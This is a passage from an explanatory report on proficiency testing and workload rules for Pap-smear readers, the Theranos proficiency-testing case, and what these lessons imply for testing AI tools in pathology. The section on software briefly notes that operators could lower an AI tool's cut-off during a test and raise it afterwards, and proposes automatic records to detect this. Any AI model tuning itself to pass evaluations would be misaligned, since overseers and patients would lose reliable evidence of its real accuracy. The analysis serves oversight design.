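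R. Marshall Austin, a cytopathologist, argued in CAP Today's *Past now present with* that the scandals had come largely from bad management, which gave staff too many slides, rather than from unqualified readers. If he is right, an annual exam was a poor remedy, because a competent reader could pass an unhurried test of ten slides and still miss cancers at the end of a day spent rushing through hundreds. CLIA's limit on daily workload addresses overwork more directly.

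### Whether test answers resemble everyday reading

The best study of whether test scores reflect daily work predates national testing. Keenlyside, Collins and colleagues (1999), in *Do proficiency test results correlate with the work performance of screeners*, re-examined smears from 40,245 women that 81 screeners had originally read, then compared each screener's accuracy with their score on a ten-slide test. The rank correlation was 0.24. Squaring it suggests that test rank accounted for only about 6% of the variation in work rank. A ten-slide test is noisy, so the correlation probably understates the link between skill and daily accuracy, but the same noise makes a single score a poor measure of how well someone reads patients' slides.

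Readers also seem to miss far fewer serious abnormalities in tests than in routine work. In Keenlyside and colleagues' study, the original screeners had classified 15% of high-grade lesions, the most serious precancerous changes, as normal. *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* (Crothers, Booth and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants in CAP's 2006–2007 tests misread as negative only about 1% of slides with high-grade lesions or cancer. The studies are years apart and the test slides were unusually clear examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable. People taking the test also know that at least one of the ten slides shows a high-grade lesion or cancer, whereas in most laboratories fewer than one smear in a hundred shows a high-grade lesion.

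The scoring also encourages caution. A pathologist who gets nine slides right but calls a high-grade slide negative loses a further five points and fails with 85, while one whose only mistake is calling a negative slide high-grade passes with 90. Pathologists are therefore more likely to pass if they call doubtful slides abnormal. An earlier study cited by Crothers and colleagues found that both pathologists and cytotechnologists did this more often in the 2006 test than with the same slides in an educational programme.

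Crothers and colleagues' own analysis of 420,079 responses to negative slides had more mixed results. The rate of serious false alarms on ordinary negative slides rose from 1.0% in the educational programme to 1.4% when the test counted. Across all kinds of negative slide, however, pathologists' rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, possibly because many could see a cytotechnologist's marks and answers during the test. Some readers probably do answer defensively, but the effect depends on the slide and on who has already looked at it.

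### Bringing computers into Pap screening

Regulators allowed computers in Pap screening gradually, at first to help select slides for a second look while people still made the diagnosis. CLIA's rules require a supervisor or another senior reader to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists call negative. In 1996 the Medicare agency confirmed that laboratories could use an automated reader to choose slides for quality-control review, and the FDA had recently approved another system, Papnet, as an adjunct to conventional reading (In Vivo (1996)).

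Later systems selected parts of the slide for the cytotechnologist to look at first. Because this saves time, regulators had to decide how these slides count toward the limit of 100 per person per day. Under federal guidance, a slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist checks only the selected areas, as one if they examine the entire slide by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. A cytotechnologist who checks the selected areas on 100 slides and then examines 30 of those in full has a total of 70 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5 = 80 for the day, which is within the limit. The laboratory's supervisor must set a lower limit for anyone who can't work accurately at the maximum pace.

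The individual exam has adapted less well to new technology. A presenter complained to the federal laboratory advisory committee that the exam ignored computer-assisted screening (CDC). CMS has approved two programmes for 2026, from CAP and the American Society for Clinical Pathology, but both must still grade individual readers.

CLIA requires staff to examine cytology slides on the premises of a certified laboratory, a rule that makes less sense for digital images than for glass slides. Laboratories have had more reason to want remote reading since the FDA authorised Hologic's digital cytology system in 2024. The Association for Pathology Informatics has offered to help CMS develop evidence-based standards for digital and remote cytology. In July 2026, CMS was still asking for advice on how CLIA should apply to facilities that handle only data.

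### What inspectors may not see

Inspection catches some dangerous laboratories. Between 1992 and 1994, federal regulators closed ten cytology laboratories as threats to public health, fewer than 1% of those with a CLIA certificate (CDC). That count leaves out any dangerous laboratories that inspectors missed.

Theranos, a blood-testing company, is a well-known example of a certified laboratory that failed patients. Former employees told the Wall Street Journal in 2015 that the company had run proficiency samples on both its own Edison device and conventional machines and got different results. They said managers then told staff to report only the results from the conventional machines, although the laboratory was using the Edison for some patients' tests. Employees have also said that an inspector who visited in 2013 did not see the room containing the Edisons. Inspectors returned in 2015,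 after a former employee complained, and found that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. The following year Theranos voided two years of Edison results.

The inspector in 2013 could check only the equipment and records that the company revealed, and the proficiency scores came from machines that the company did not use for many patients' samples. Most laboratories are honest, but the case shows that a good score is little evidence of accurate patient testing unless someone confirms which system produced it.

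### Which lessons apply to software

The NordiQC follow-up suggests that proficiency testing helps when a laboratory learns what is wrong and can change it. A laboratory with a failing AI tool can adjust its stain or scanner, but it can't retrain the vendor's model. The test organiser would therefore need to tell the laboratory whether the fault was in its stain, its scanner or the model, and report faults in the model to the vendor.

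The Danish results apply almost unchanged to software. A scheme that tests only whether a tool finds cancer offers no assurance that it grades tumours correctly, and laboratories may drift most on the tasks that no one scores.

Retraining and retesting depend much more on the test-taker being a person. A pathologist who fails can study and try again, but a locked program can't. A nervous pathologist may also answer defensively during a test. Software doesn't, but its operators could lower its cut-off for the test and raise it afterwards. An automatic record of the cut-off would make this easier to detect than a pathologist's change of habit.

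Workload limits also depend on people, but AI makes them more relevant because someone still has to review its output. In the lymph node study that Yousef and colleagues describe, AI cut the mean reading time per slide by more than half. A hospital could use the time saved for more careful reading or give each pathologist twice as many slides. CLIA sets no daily limit for pathologists reading biopsies, so its Pap test rules would not prevent that increase.

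CLIA's cytology rules also contain a check that laboratories could copy for AI. When a woman's smear shows a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any negative smears it holds from her previous five years. A laboratory that found prostate cancer could likewise retrieve the patient's earlier benign biopsies, have a pathologist re-read them and look up what the tool had reported at the time. Some of the cancers would be new, but the pathologist and the tool would both have missed others, and incident reports and counts of disagreements rarely reveal those shared misses.
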